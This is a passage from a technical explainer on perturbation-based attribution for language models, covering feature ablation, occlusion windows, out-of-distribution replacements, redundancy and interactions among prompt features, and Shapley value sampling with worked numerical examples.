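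Feng and colleagues only partly accept that the importance scores were wrong. In another example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage describes two teams. Without the word "Broncos" the question has no clear answer, but the model remained just as confident. Feature ablation would accurately give "Broncos" a score near zero, because the model's confidence did not depend on the word. The method is less helpful when the strange behaviour appears only after several words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed.

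Hooker and colleagues argued earlier that one can't tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a particular trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the output. They object instead that a model has learned nothing about inputs it never saw in training, so its response to them, and therefore the score, depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. People who read an attribution score expect it to show what the model learned from data.

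They also measured how much different replacements reduce accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks, ten times each with different random seeds, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for every type of replacement, so differences in accuracy should come from the replacement and not from the choice of tokens.

Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better of these two beat the third-best option by up to 5.48 percentage points. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. Averaging over words proposed by another language model produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because the proposed words contain misleading information of their own.

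These results come from classifiers, and both models that Hase and colleagues used had seen mask tokens during pretraining, so their ranking may not apply to text-generating models. Recent papers disagree about those models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and claims that this removes their meaning without creating out-of-distribution inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) regards a perturbation as valid only if the model was trained on that kind of altered input, and concludes that perturbation methods in general fail this condition. The second position is more convincing for a model that has never seen a mask token, because calling a token a mask doesn't teach the model to treat it as a blank.

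Jacobian Scopes is one of the few papers to compare replacements directly on text-generating models. It ranks attribution methods by how the output changes when the tokens they select are replaced, first with zero embeddings and then with padding tokens. Its own method came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset with padding tokens, and its position relative to the other methods stayed the same on the LLaMA and Qwen models. This suggests that the choice between these two replacements doesn't greatly affect which method looks best. The comparison doesn't show that individual token scores are stable, and both replacements are unnatural, so they could share a bias.

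*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, raises another difficulty: large models can answer from what they learned in training. If a prompt includes a passage saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the model may give the same answer without it. The passage then scores near zero. This score accurately measures how much the passage changed the output, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage when it was there.

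### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is to use replacements that read naturally. Hand-picked ones take work and, as "Rome" shows, add information of their own. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, automate the choice by having RoBERTa propose the new words. Their method calculates scores for one output token as follows:

1. It starts with random scores for all the tokens in the context.
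2. It picks 30% of the tokens at random and replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions.
3. It measures how far the probability of the target falls. A fall raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of the others.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the top-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. By default, this means that the target is still among the model's three most likely tokens after RoBERTa's predictions have replaced the lowest-scoring 70% of the context.

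The final scores are all positive and add up to 1, so they can't show that a token made the output less likely. Zhao and Shan average the results of three runs to reduce the effect of the random choices. The Inseq library includes the method, also with a default replacement rate of 30%.

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models with about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They compared it with seven other methods on two measures of faithfulness: how much the output changes when high-scoring tokens are degraded, and how well the output is preserved when those tokens are kept. ReAGent had the best result in 17 of 18 averages over tasks or models. However, the other methods were based on gradients, attention or a linear approximation (LIME), and did not include feature ablation, occlusion or Shapley value sampling. Both measures degrade tokens by setting random parts of their embeddings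 to zero, so the out-of-distribution objection applies to the test as well.

The experiment also gives little evidence that natural replacements produce more faithful scores. The results in Zhao and Shan's appendix are mixed, although they say that other replacements performed poorly. Random tokens from the vocabulary scored higher than RoBERTa's predictions on the first measure for all six models, and on the second for four. RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed. It needed an average of 108 to 364 steps, depending on the model, while random tokens needed 3,126 to 4,878.

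Replacements from another language model also depend on what that model tends to predict. RoBERTa might fill the gap in "Anna moved to …, near the Eiffel Tower" with the original word, "Paris", which would make that word seem unimportant. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that synthetic inputs may contain patterns that the tested model can exploit, and mentions that language models tend to prefer their own text. The rewritten questions in *Walk the Talk?* raise the same concern.

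A second reply is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that these become familiar. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced question about a text grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

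Scores computed after retraining explain the retrained model rather than the original. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. Removing them lowered the ordinary model's confidence by an average of 55.78 points and the retrained model's by only 31.62. With a difference this large, scores from the retrained model may not apply to the original. Retraining is also impossible for anyone who can only send prompts to a company's model.

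Other researchers try to keep the changes to the input small. *Noiser* adds noise to the token embeddings, keeping it small enough that the model's prediction doesn't change, and scores tokens by how well the prediction withstands the noise. The inputs stay closer to normal text, but this method tests only sensitivity to small changes, as do the near-synonyms that Rauba and colleagues use.

Another option is to estimate the damage and subtract it. XU-RS measures how much the model's uncertainty changes when the embedding of the highest-ranked token is set to zero, then subtracts the average change for 20 randomly drawn tokens from the same question. This would remove the damage from the result if setting any token to zero did the same amount of damage. But losing a verb may disrupt a sentence more than losing an adjective, so some of the difference could still come from the damage.

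## Feature ablation and occlusion: hiding one piece or one window at a time

Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time, while occlusion replaces a window that slides along the input and can cover several features at once. Papers on both methods usually cite the same experiment on photographs.

### A grey square on a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or guessed it from the surroundings. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which passes an image through layers of learned filters. They had trained it on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square and ran the classifier, repeating this with the square in different positions across the whole image. For each position they recorded the probability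 of the correct class, the most probable class and the activity of one feature map, which is the output of a single filter across the image. They chose the map in the top convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

The paper shows results for three photographs. In the first, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". In the second, labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third, the strongest map responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class, "Afghan hound", depended on the dog.

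Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but the last two show that the choice of output matters. A map of the filter's activity would have highlighted the text on the car, whereas a map of the class probability highlighted the wheel.

In a second experiment they covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs looking at the camera, to see whether the network's internal features changed in the same way each time. For each photograph they subtracted the feature vector of the covered image from that of the original and kept only the sign of each entry. They then scored how often the signs differed between each pair of photographs. A lower score means covering that part had a more consistent effect.

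| Part covered | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the scores for the eyes are clearly lower than the score for random parts, which suggests that the network represents eyes similarly in different dogs. The evidence for the nose is weaker because its range of scores overlaps with that for random parts. In layer 7, the differences almost disappear, perhaps because the higher layers distinguish between breeds. The experiment used only five dogs, and Zeiler and Fergus left it out of the version they published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014.

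Their maps show the probability of the class while the square is in place, so important regions have low values. Later papers subtract this probability from the probability for the original image, so important regions have high values and regions with no effect have a value of zero.

### From image patches to words

The method soon spread from images to text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased parts of what a text classifier works with: single dimensions of the word vectors, units in the hidden layers, and whole words. They erased a dimension by setting it to zero. The importance of a word was the loss in the log-probability of the correct label, relative to its original size:

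importance = (log-probability with the word − log-probability without it) / |log-probability with the word|

(The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign to the paper's own tables, which give positive scores to words that help the model.)

In the example about Anna, replacing "Paris" lowers the log-probability of "France" from −0.8 to −1.0, so the relative importance of "Paris" is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Replacing "French" lowers it by 1 nat, so "French" scores 1.25. The division doesn't change the order of the features within a prompt, but it makes scores from different prompts hard to compare. If the model had given "France" a probability of 99%, the same loss of 1 nat would score about 100. This may explain some of the very high scores that Li and colleagues report, such as 104 for "masterpiece".

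They compared three models that rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. The most accurate, at 52.6%, was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions and uses gates to control what it retains. It had the highest score of the three for nine of the ten sentiment words in one of their tables. For example, "greatest" scored 9.46 for this model, 5.59 for an LSTM that reads in one direction and 0.74 for a simpler network without gates.

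*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the plain difference in output instead. Its method, Occlusion-1, sets one input at a time to zero and subtracts the new output from the original.

The word "occlusion" has two meanings in the literature. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), it means a sliding window, while in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* it means setting features to zero one by one. The two meanings coincide when the window covers a single feature, as in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), where it covers one word. Captum's documentation uses "occlusion" only for the sliding window and "feature ablation" for the one-at-a-time method.

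"Leave-one-out" and "blank-out" are near-synonyms of feature ablation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "leave-one-out" for the scores of the tokens in a prompt. "Omission" usually means deleting the word without replacing it. Despite its similar name, "leave-one-covariate-out" measures how useful a feature is for training a model.

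### Feature ablation step by step

Feature ablation scores feature i with the formula introduced earlier:

φᵢ = v(all) − v(all without i)

To score "Paris", the method computes v for the original prompt (−0.8) and for the prompt with "Paris" replaced by "a city" (−1.0), then subtracts the second value from the first, which gives 0.2 nats. It restores "Paris" before replacing the next feature. "The Eiffel Tower" also scores 0.2, and "French" scores 1.0.

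The score is one of the feature's four marginal contributions, the one with all other features present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about occlusion, which measures what a patch adds to the rest of the input and ignores every other combination. The score measures exactly how much less likely the output becomes when only that feature is replaced, which is what someone needs to know to shorten a prompt by one sentence. It is less suitable for explaining where the whole probability came from. The three scores add up to 1.4 nats, but replacing all three features lowers the log-probability from −0.8 to −6.0, a drop of 5.2 nats, so the scores leave 3.8 nats unexplained.

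### Negative scores

Li and colleagues looked for words with negative scores in film reviews to find out what caused their best model's errors. The table shows four of their examples.

| Word | Score | Correct label | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| revelatory | −0.90 | negative | "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" |
| skip | −0.83 | positive | "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" |
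| bonehead | −0.82 | very positive | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" |
| enjoying | −0.81 | negative | "i should be enjoying this" |

Each word usually signals the opposite of what the review says. The scores are relative, so −0.90 means that erasing "revelatory" brought the log-probability of the correct label 90% closer to zero. A score can't go below −1, because at that point the model is certain of the correct label. Positive scores have no such limit, so the sizes of positive and negative scores aren't comparable.

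The meaning of a score depends on the target. Li and colleagues scored the correct label, so a negative score marks a word that pushed the model away from that label. If they had scored the model's own wrong answer instead, the same word would probably have had a positive score.

Some versions of the method discard the sign of the change in the output. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) replaces characters in a sequence and takes the absolute value of the change. The resulting score shows how much a character affects the output, but not in which direction. "Revelatory" would then look like important evidence for the correct label.

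### When two features carry the same information

"Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" are the strongest evidence for "France", but they score only 0.2 each because they are redundant and ablation never removes both at once. The table compares the sum of the individual scores with the loss when several features are replaced together.

| Features replaced together | Sum of their scores | Actual loss, nats |
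|---|---|---|
| "Paris" and "French" | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "the Eiffel Tower" and "French" | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| all three | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The scores add up correctly for the first two pairs but miss more than 90% of the loss for the redundant pair. Ancona and colleagues formalized this comparison as a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set of n features, the scores sum to the change in output when those features are removed together. Feature ablation always has it for n = 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that neither ablation nor any of the gradient-based methods they studied has it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't also describe how features interact.

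They then measured how well the sums matched the actual changes, using 100 random sets of features for each input and set size. In all their experiments, the correlation for feature ablation fell steadily as the sets grew. It stayed high only for models close to linear, such as a small sentiment classifier in which each word contributed almost independently. Similarly, in an experiment on an image of a handwritten digit, removing the pixels that ablation ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, mattered more.

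Redundancy can also cause errors in procedures that use ablation scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for deciding whether a model's answer came from the prompt or from its training. The rule sets negative ablation scores to zero and divides each remaining score by their sum. A segment with at least an equal share counts as a source of the answer, and a segment with less counts as information the model mostly had from training. In the example, where an equal share is one third, "French" has 71% of the total, and "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" have 14% each. Both places would therefore count as information mostly from training, although the probability of "France" falls from 44.9% to 0.67% when both are removed from the prompt.

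### How often redundancy matters

Real documents repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions about long documents from a standard benchmark. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the benchmark listed as its source. Financial reports had the most repetition, with such copies for 14 of 26 questions in a larger sample.

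They then tested four models on questions where the input contained at least two copies of the fact. Hiding the listed source left 76–94% of the correct answers intact, while hiding every known copy left 20–53%. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers survived the first change but not the second, so a test that hides one place at a time would miss that these answers depended on the fact. When a fact appeared only once, hiding it left 11–33% of the answers intact.

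Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, and Yuan and colleagues chose those questions because they had copies, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. They also measured whether the answer stayed correct, not how its log-probability changed. An ablation score could still show a small loss when the answer stays correct, as it does for "Paris".

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) creates the same situation on purpose by adding full or partial copies of retrieved passages to the prompt. It describes the failure as structural because it affects methods that score each piece by its marginal effect, regardless of how the model works internally.

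A prompt can also repeat information the model has memorized, like the earlier passage about where the Eiffel Tower is. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used the drop in likelihood after removing one passage to trace where claims in generated answers came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results for six models ranged from 0.541 to 0.667. Removing all the passages raised the range only to 0.619–0.751. According to the paper, the drops in likelihood are small because the model can fall back on the remaining passages or on memory. Removing more of the prompt keeps the model from using the other passages but not its memory.

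### Replacing redundant features together

If the redundant features are known in advance, the simplest solution is to treat them as one feature. Replacing "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" together lowers the log-probability from −0.8 to −5.0, so the group scores 4.2. "French" still scores 1.0. The two scores now add up to 5.2, the full change, because "French" doesn't interact with the group.

As with any group, the single score doesn't show which member mattered. Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse. Hiding one copy of a fact tests whether that passage is necessary, and hiding all copies tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Even together, the two tests can't answer the third question, which is which copy the model read.

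In a long document, someone first has to find the copies. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a model that writes the fact as a sentence, searches the document for passages that might repeat it and checks each candidate before hiding it. For three models, this reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%, compared with 20–24% when they hid all the copies in their annotations. The search still missed about half of the pages with copies. Hiding every passage that contained the same number or phrase reduced survival further, to 8–21%, but hid three times as much of the document. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the questions without copies, compared with 3.3% when they hid only the checked passages.

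Li and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's answer. This search can find groups that nobody suspected. Suppose the most probable answer about Anna changes once the probability of "France" falls below 10%. Replacing any single feature leaves it at 16.5% or more, and replacing both "French" and one of the places leaves it at 13.5%. The smallest set that works is "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower", the two features that ablation ranks last.

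Testing every combination of words takes too long for a real text, so Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose which words to erase. It received a reward only if the classifier's answer changed, and a larger one for erasing fewer words. They applied it to hotel reviews, using classifiers that predicted separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. For one classifier it mostly picked phrases about the right aspect, while for another it needed more words and sometimes erased passages about other aspects. They concluded that the first classifier was better, but the model choosing the words also used each classifier's internal vectors, so the search may have worked less well for one of them. The method also produces a set of words rather than a score for each word, and the set is not guaranteed to be the smallest that changes the answer.

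Information can also be redundant in the training data without being redundant for the trained model. In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that classifiers using GloVe word vectors relied heavily on dimension 31 for almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained the classifiers, dimension 26 took its place, and accuracy at labelling parts of speech barely changed, from 0.912 to 0.915. The high score for dimension 31 was correct for the original model, but it didn't mean that a model needs that dimension to do the task. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* likewise distinguishes a feature's occlusion score, which can be large, from its usefulness for training, which can still be small.

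### Sliding a window over the prompt

Occlusion replaces neighbouring features together, so nobody has to know in advance which ones are redundant. It has two settings. The window size w is the number of features replaced at once, and the stride s is the number of positions the window moves each time. The score of a window W is the loss when all its features are replaced:

score of W = v(all) − v(all without the features in W)

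In occlusion, a feature's score is the average change in the output over the hidden windows that contain it. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) define the score this way for words in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, and Captum uses the same calculation.

For a prompt with n features, a window of w features and a stride of s, the number of windows is (n − w)/s, rounded up, plus 1. With ten features and a window of three, a stride of 1 gives eight windows and a stride of 2 gives five. With a stride of 2, the last window contains only features 9 and 10 because the prompt ends there. The stride shouldn't be larger than the window, or some features will never be replaced. If the stride equals the window size, the windows don't overlap, and the method is the same as feature ablation with groups of fixed size. If both are 1, it is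 ordinary feature ablation.

With a window of two and a stride of 1, the example has two windows:

| Window | Features left | v | Score of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" | "French" | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| "the Eiffel Tower" and "French" | "Paris" | −2.0 | 1.2 |

"Paris" is only in the first window, so it scores 4.2, and "French" is only in the second, so it scores 1.2. "The Eiffel Tower" is in both, so it scores the average of the two, (4.2 + 1.2)/2 = 2.7.

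### What a wider window gains and loses

Hiding a window at a time reveals the redundancy that did not show up under ablation. The score for "Paris" rises from 0.2 to 4.2, above the score for "French", which is the right order if we want to know where most of the probability came from.

The individual scores are less precise, however. "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" have the same effect on v in every combination, yet one scores 4.2 and the other 2.7, only because "the Eiffel Tower" shares a window with its neighbor "French". The three scores add up to 8.1, well above the full change of 5.2, because "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" both receive credit for the same information. The scores are therefore more useful for locating the important regions than for dividing up the total change.

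The window also misses redundant features that are far apart. Suppose the French class came between the two places in the sentence, and all values of v stayed the same. The two windows would be "Paris" with "French" and "French" with "the Eiffel Tower". Each scores 1.2, so all three features score 1.2, and the scores don't show that two of them are redundant. A window of three would cover both places but also everything else, so every feature would score 5.2. In a real prompt, a window measured in tokens also covers the words in between, such as "near", which may have effects of their own.

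The best window size therefore depends on how the evidence is distributed. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this by covering parts of a photograph with grey patches of different sizes. Only the larger patches produced a map that focused on the main subject.

Poerner and colleagues tested windows of one, three and seven words on text classifiers, replacing the words in each window with vectors of zeros. In two tests, they joined ten sentences from different documents and had the classifier label the result. A method succeeded if its highest-scoring word came from a document with that label. In the third test, a classifier read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. A method succeeded if its highest-scoring word was the subject. The table shows the average success rate over the classifiers in each test.

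| Test | One word | Three words | Seven words | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 74% | 78% | 84% | 68% (random word) |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | 74% | 73% | 75% | 21% (random word) |
| Subject of the verb | 87% | 73% | 64% | 67% (last word before the verb) |

The longest window did best on reviews, beating the single word for all five classifiers. This is probably because reviews often contain several words with the same sentiment, so removing one changes little. Poerner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbation methods can miss relevant inputs when there are more of them than the window covers. But when the task is to find the subject of a verb, the evidence is usually a single word. A window of seven gives that word's neighbours nearly the same score, and the method does slightly worse than always choosing the last word.

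These were older networks with a small set of possible labels, so the exact window sizes may not carry over to a large language model. The trade-off should still apply, because it follows from averaging over windows. Running more than one window size is a useful check. If a region scores much higher with a wide window than any of its words does alone, it probably contains redundant information.

### When features work only together

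Ablation can also give too much credit. Consider a prompt with two statements, "Anna's passport is in the red box" and "The red box is in the garage", followed by a question about where the passport is. Suppose the log-probability of the target, "garage", is −0.5 when both statements are present and −4.5 when either or both are replaced, so neither statement helps without the other.

Replacing either statement alone lowers the log-probability by 4.0 nats, so each scores 4.0. Replacing both also lowers it by only 4.0, so adding the scores to get 8.0 would count the same 4.0 nats twice. Each score is correct by itself, since the answer does depend on each statement, but it would be wrong to conclude that the passport statement contributes 4.0 nats wherever it appears.

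*Local Additive Feature Attribution* claims that the occlusion score is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside it. Statistical independence isn't enough, because ablation would still give each statement 4.0 nats even if which box holds the passport and where the box stands were unrelated facts. The Shapley value splits the 4.0 nats equally between the two statements because their roles are identical. The two methods are certain to agree only if the features don't interact in the model's output.

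One extra evaluation, with both features replaced, can show how a pair interacts. If the drop is larger than the sum of their separate scores, the features are at least partly redundant, like "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" (a drop of 4.2 against a sum of 0.4). If it is smaller, they depend on each other, like the two statements about the passport (4.0 against 8.0). The same comparison for the whole prompt is less reliable, because the two errors have opposite signs and can cancel. In a prompt with one redundant pair and one pair that works only together, the scores could add up to the right total even though all four are misleading.

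## Shapley value sampling: averaging over random orders of adding pieces

Feature ablation gives "Paris" only 0.2 nats because it removes the name from a prompt that still mentions the Eiffel Tower. In a prompt that names neither place, adding "Paris" raises the log-probability of "France" by 4.0 nats. The Shapley value takes both cases into account. It starts with every feature at baseline, adds the features one at a time, and gives each feature the average change in log-probability from adding it, over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the joint gain among players who cooperate in a game.

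### The six orders of the example

Three features allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The table shows how many nats each feature adds in each of them.

| Order of adding | "Paris" | "the Eiffel Tower" | "French" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "the Eiffel Tower", "French" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| "Paris", "French", "the Eiffel Tower" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| "the Eiffel Tower", "Paris", "French" | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
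| "the Eiffel Tower", "French", "Paris" | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| "French", "Paris", "the Eiffel Tower" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| "French", "the Eiffel Tower", "Paris" | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

In the third order, for example, "the Eiffel Tower" raises the log-probability from −6.0 to −2.0, "Paris" raises it to −1.8, and "French" raises it to −0.8. Whichever place comes first contributes 4.0 nats and the other contributes 0.2. Each place comes first in half of the orders, so both score 2.1. The scores add up to 5.2 nats, the full change from the prompt with no features to the complete prompt. The scores from feature ablation added up to 1.4 nats, and those from the sliding window of two features added up to 8.1.

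Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, because a contribution depends only on which features are already present and not on the order in which they arrived. Grouping the orders by the set S of features that come before feature i gives the subset formula, where n is the number of features:

φᵢ = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first factorial counts the ways to arrange the features before i, the second counts the ways to arrange those after it, and n! counts all orders. For "Paris", the weight is 1/3 when no other feature is present, 1/6 when only "the Eiffel Tower" or only "French" is, and 1/3 when both are. The score for "Paris" is therefore 4.0/3 + 0.2/6 + 4.0/6 + 0.2/3 = 2.1, the same as in the table.

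### What the four axioms require

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the total has all of the following properties, which the literature calls axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero.
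- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Each axiom excludes rules that the other three would allow. The table applies four such rules to the example.

| Rule | "Paris" | "the Eiffel Tower" | "French" | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | efficiency |
| Contributions in a single fixed order | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | symmetry |
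| Equal shares for all features | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | null player |
| Equal shares for all features that ever change v | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | linearity |
| Shapley value | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | none |

The last two equal-share rules give the same result here because all three features affect v. If the prompt had a fourth feature with no effect on v, only the first of these two rules would give it a share.

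*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the fixed-order rule to refute a claim by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, that symmetry follows from other properties. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses the rule that divides the total among the features with an effect to show how much depends on linearity.

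Ablation satisfies all the Shapley axioms except efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the full change in the model's output. Anyone who doesn't need this property therefore has no reason in the axioms to prefer Shapley values to ablation.

### From players to pieces of a prompt

Shapley's theorem applies to games in which every group of players has a value. A model takes a complete input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it until someone defines what the model receives when features are absent. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use a linear model with height, weight and gender as features to show how much this definition matters. They replace each absent feature with zero. A man's gender then gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

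A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, with first using Shapley values to explain single predictions. They started from the failure of one-at-a-time methods on redundant features. For example, the expression (1 OR 1) equals 1 because at least one of its two inputs is 1. Hiding either input alone doesn't change the answer, so a one-at-a-time method scores both as irrelevant.

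Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered every subset of the features. They defined the interaction of a set as the part of the set's joint effect that remains after subtracting the interactions of its smaller subsets, and divided each interaction equally among the features in the set. They proved that the resulting scores are the Shapley values.

In (1 OR 1), the probability of a 1 is 3/4 if both inputs are unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning either input raises it by 1/4, and learning both also raises it by only 1/4, so the interaction is 1/4 − (1/4 + 1/4) = −1/4. Each input's score is its individual effect plus half the interaction, or 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The same calculation works for the prompt about Anna. Each place adds 4.0 nats alone and the two add 4.2 together, so their interaction is 4.2 − 8.0 = −3.8 and each place scores 4.0 − 1.9 = 2.1. "French" has no interaction with the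 other pieces, so it scores 1.0.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko fill in absent features with random values, which is unnecessary for a prompt with one fixed baseline per feature. Shapley's games require the empty set to have a value of zero, but in both cases its value is usually nonzero. Subtracting that value from every v meets the requirement without changing the scores, because they depend only on differences between values.

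### Drawing orders at random

A prompt with 20 features has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The subset formula reduces the work to about a million evaluations, which is still far too many for most purposes. Sampling instead averages over a limited number of random orders.

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Shapley himself and Irwin Mann applied random sampling to voting games in 1960. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed a version for cooperative games in general. The journal article is behind a paywall, but Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, a set of lecture slides, sets out the procedure. Applied to a prompt, it works as follows:

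1. Draw an order of the features at random, with the same chance for every order.
2. Start with all features at baseline and restore them one by one in that order.
3. Compute v after each step, and record the change as the contribution of the feature just restored.
4. Repeat this for m orders and average the contributions of each feature.

The method is polynomial because, for a fixed m, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. The Python library shapiq, which also calls the method ApproShapley, computes v for the empty and full sets only once, since every order starts with the empty set and ends with the full set.

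The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Every order is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected value of a recorded contribution is its mean over all n! orders, which is the Shapley value. Averaging m contributions does not change this expected value. The estimate is also consistent, meaning it approaches the Shapley value as m grows.

Efficiency holds exactly within each order, because each step starts from the value at which the previous step ended. In the third order of the table, with "the Eiffel Tower" first, the sum is:

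[v({2}) − v(∅)] + [v({1,2}) − v({2})] + [v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2})] = v({1,2,3}) − v(∅)

The intermediate values cancel, leaving −0.8 − (−6.0) = 5.2. Every order gives this sum, so an average over any number of orders does too. A sum of 5.2 therefore confirms that the arithmetic is right, but not that the sample is large enough.

Van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*, show with an example that a small sample can mislead. The Shapley values of their three players are 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83, while an estimate from three of the six possible orders gives 3.00, 3.33 and 3.67. Both sets sum to 10, but the estimate reverses the ranking of the players, mainly because the sample contains no order in which player 1 comes last.

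With sampling, symmetry holds only on average. If "Paris" comes before "the Eiffel Tower" in k of 25 sampled orders, its estimated score is 0.2 + 3.8 × k/25. The two can't tie, because that would require k to be 12.5. The closest possible scores are 2.18 and 2.02. A small difference between two features in a sampled ranking may therefore be due only to which orders were sampled.

The exact sum also depends on using the same orders for every feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw separate orders for each feature, so the errors don't cancel and the estimated scores generally add up to slightly more or less than the total. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, note that sharing orders between features doesn't weaken the error bound for any single feature.

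### How large the sampling error is

The Shapley value of a feature is the mean of a population, namely its marginal contributions in all n! orders. Estimating it is therefore an ordinary sampling problem. As Maleki and colleagues describe, Castro and colleagues based their confidence interval on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large random sample is approximately normally distributed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the feature's contributions. The 95% margin of error for m orders, and the number of orders needed for a chosen margin e, are then:

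margin = 1.96 × σ / √m

m = (1.96 × σ / e)²

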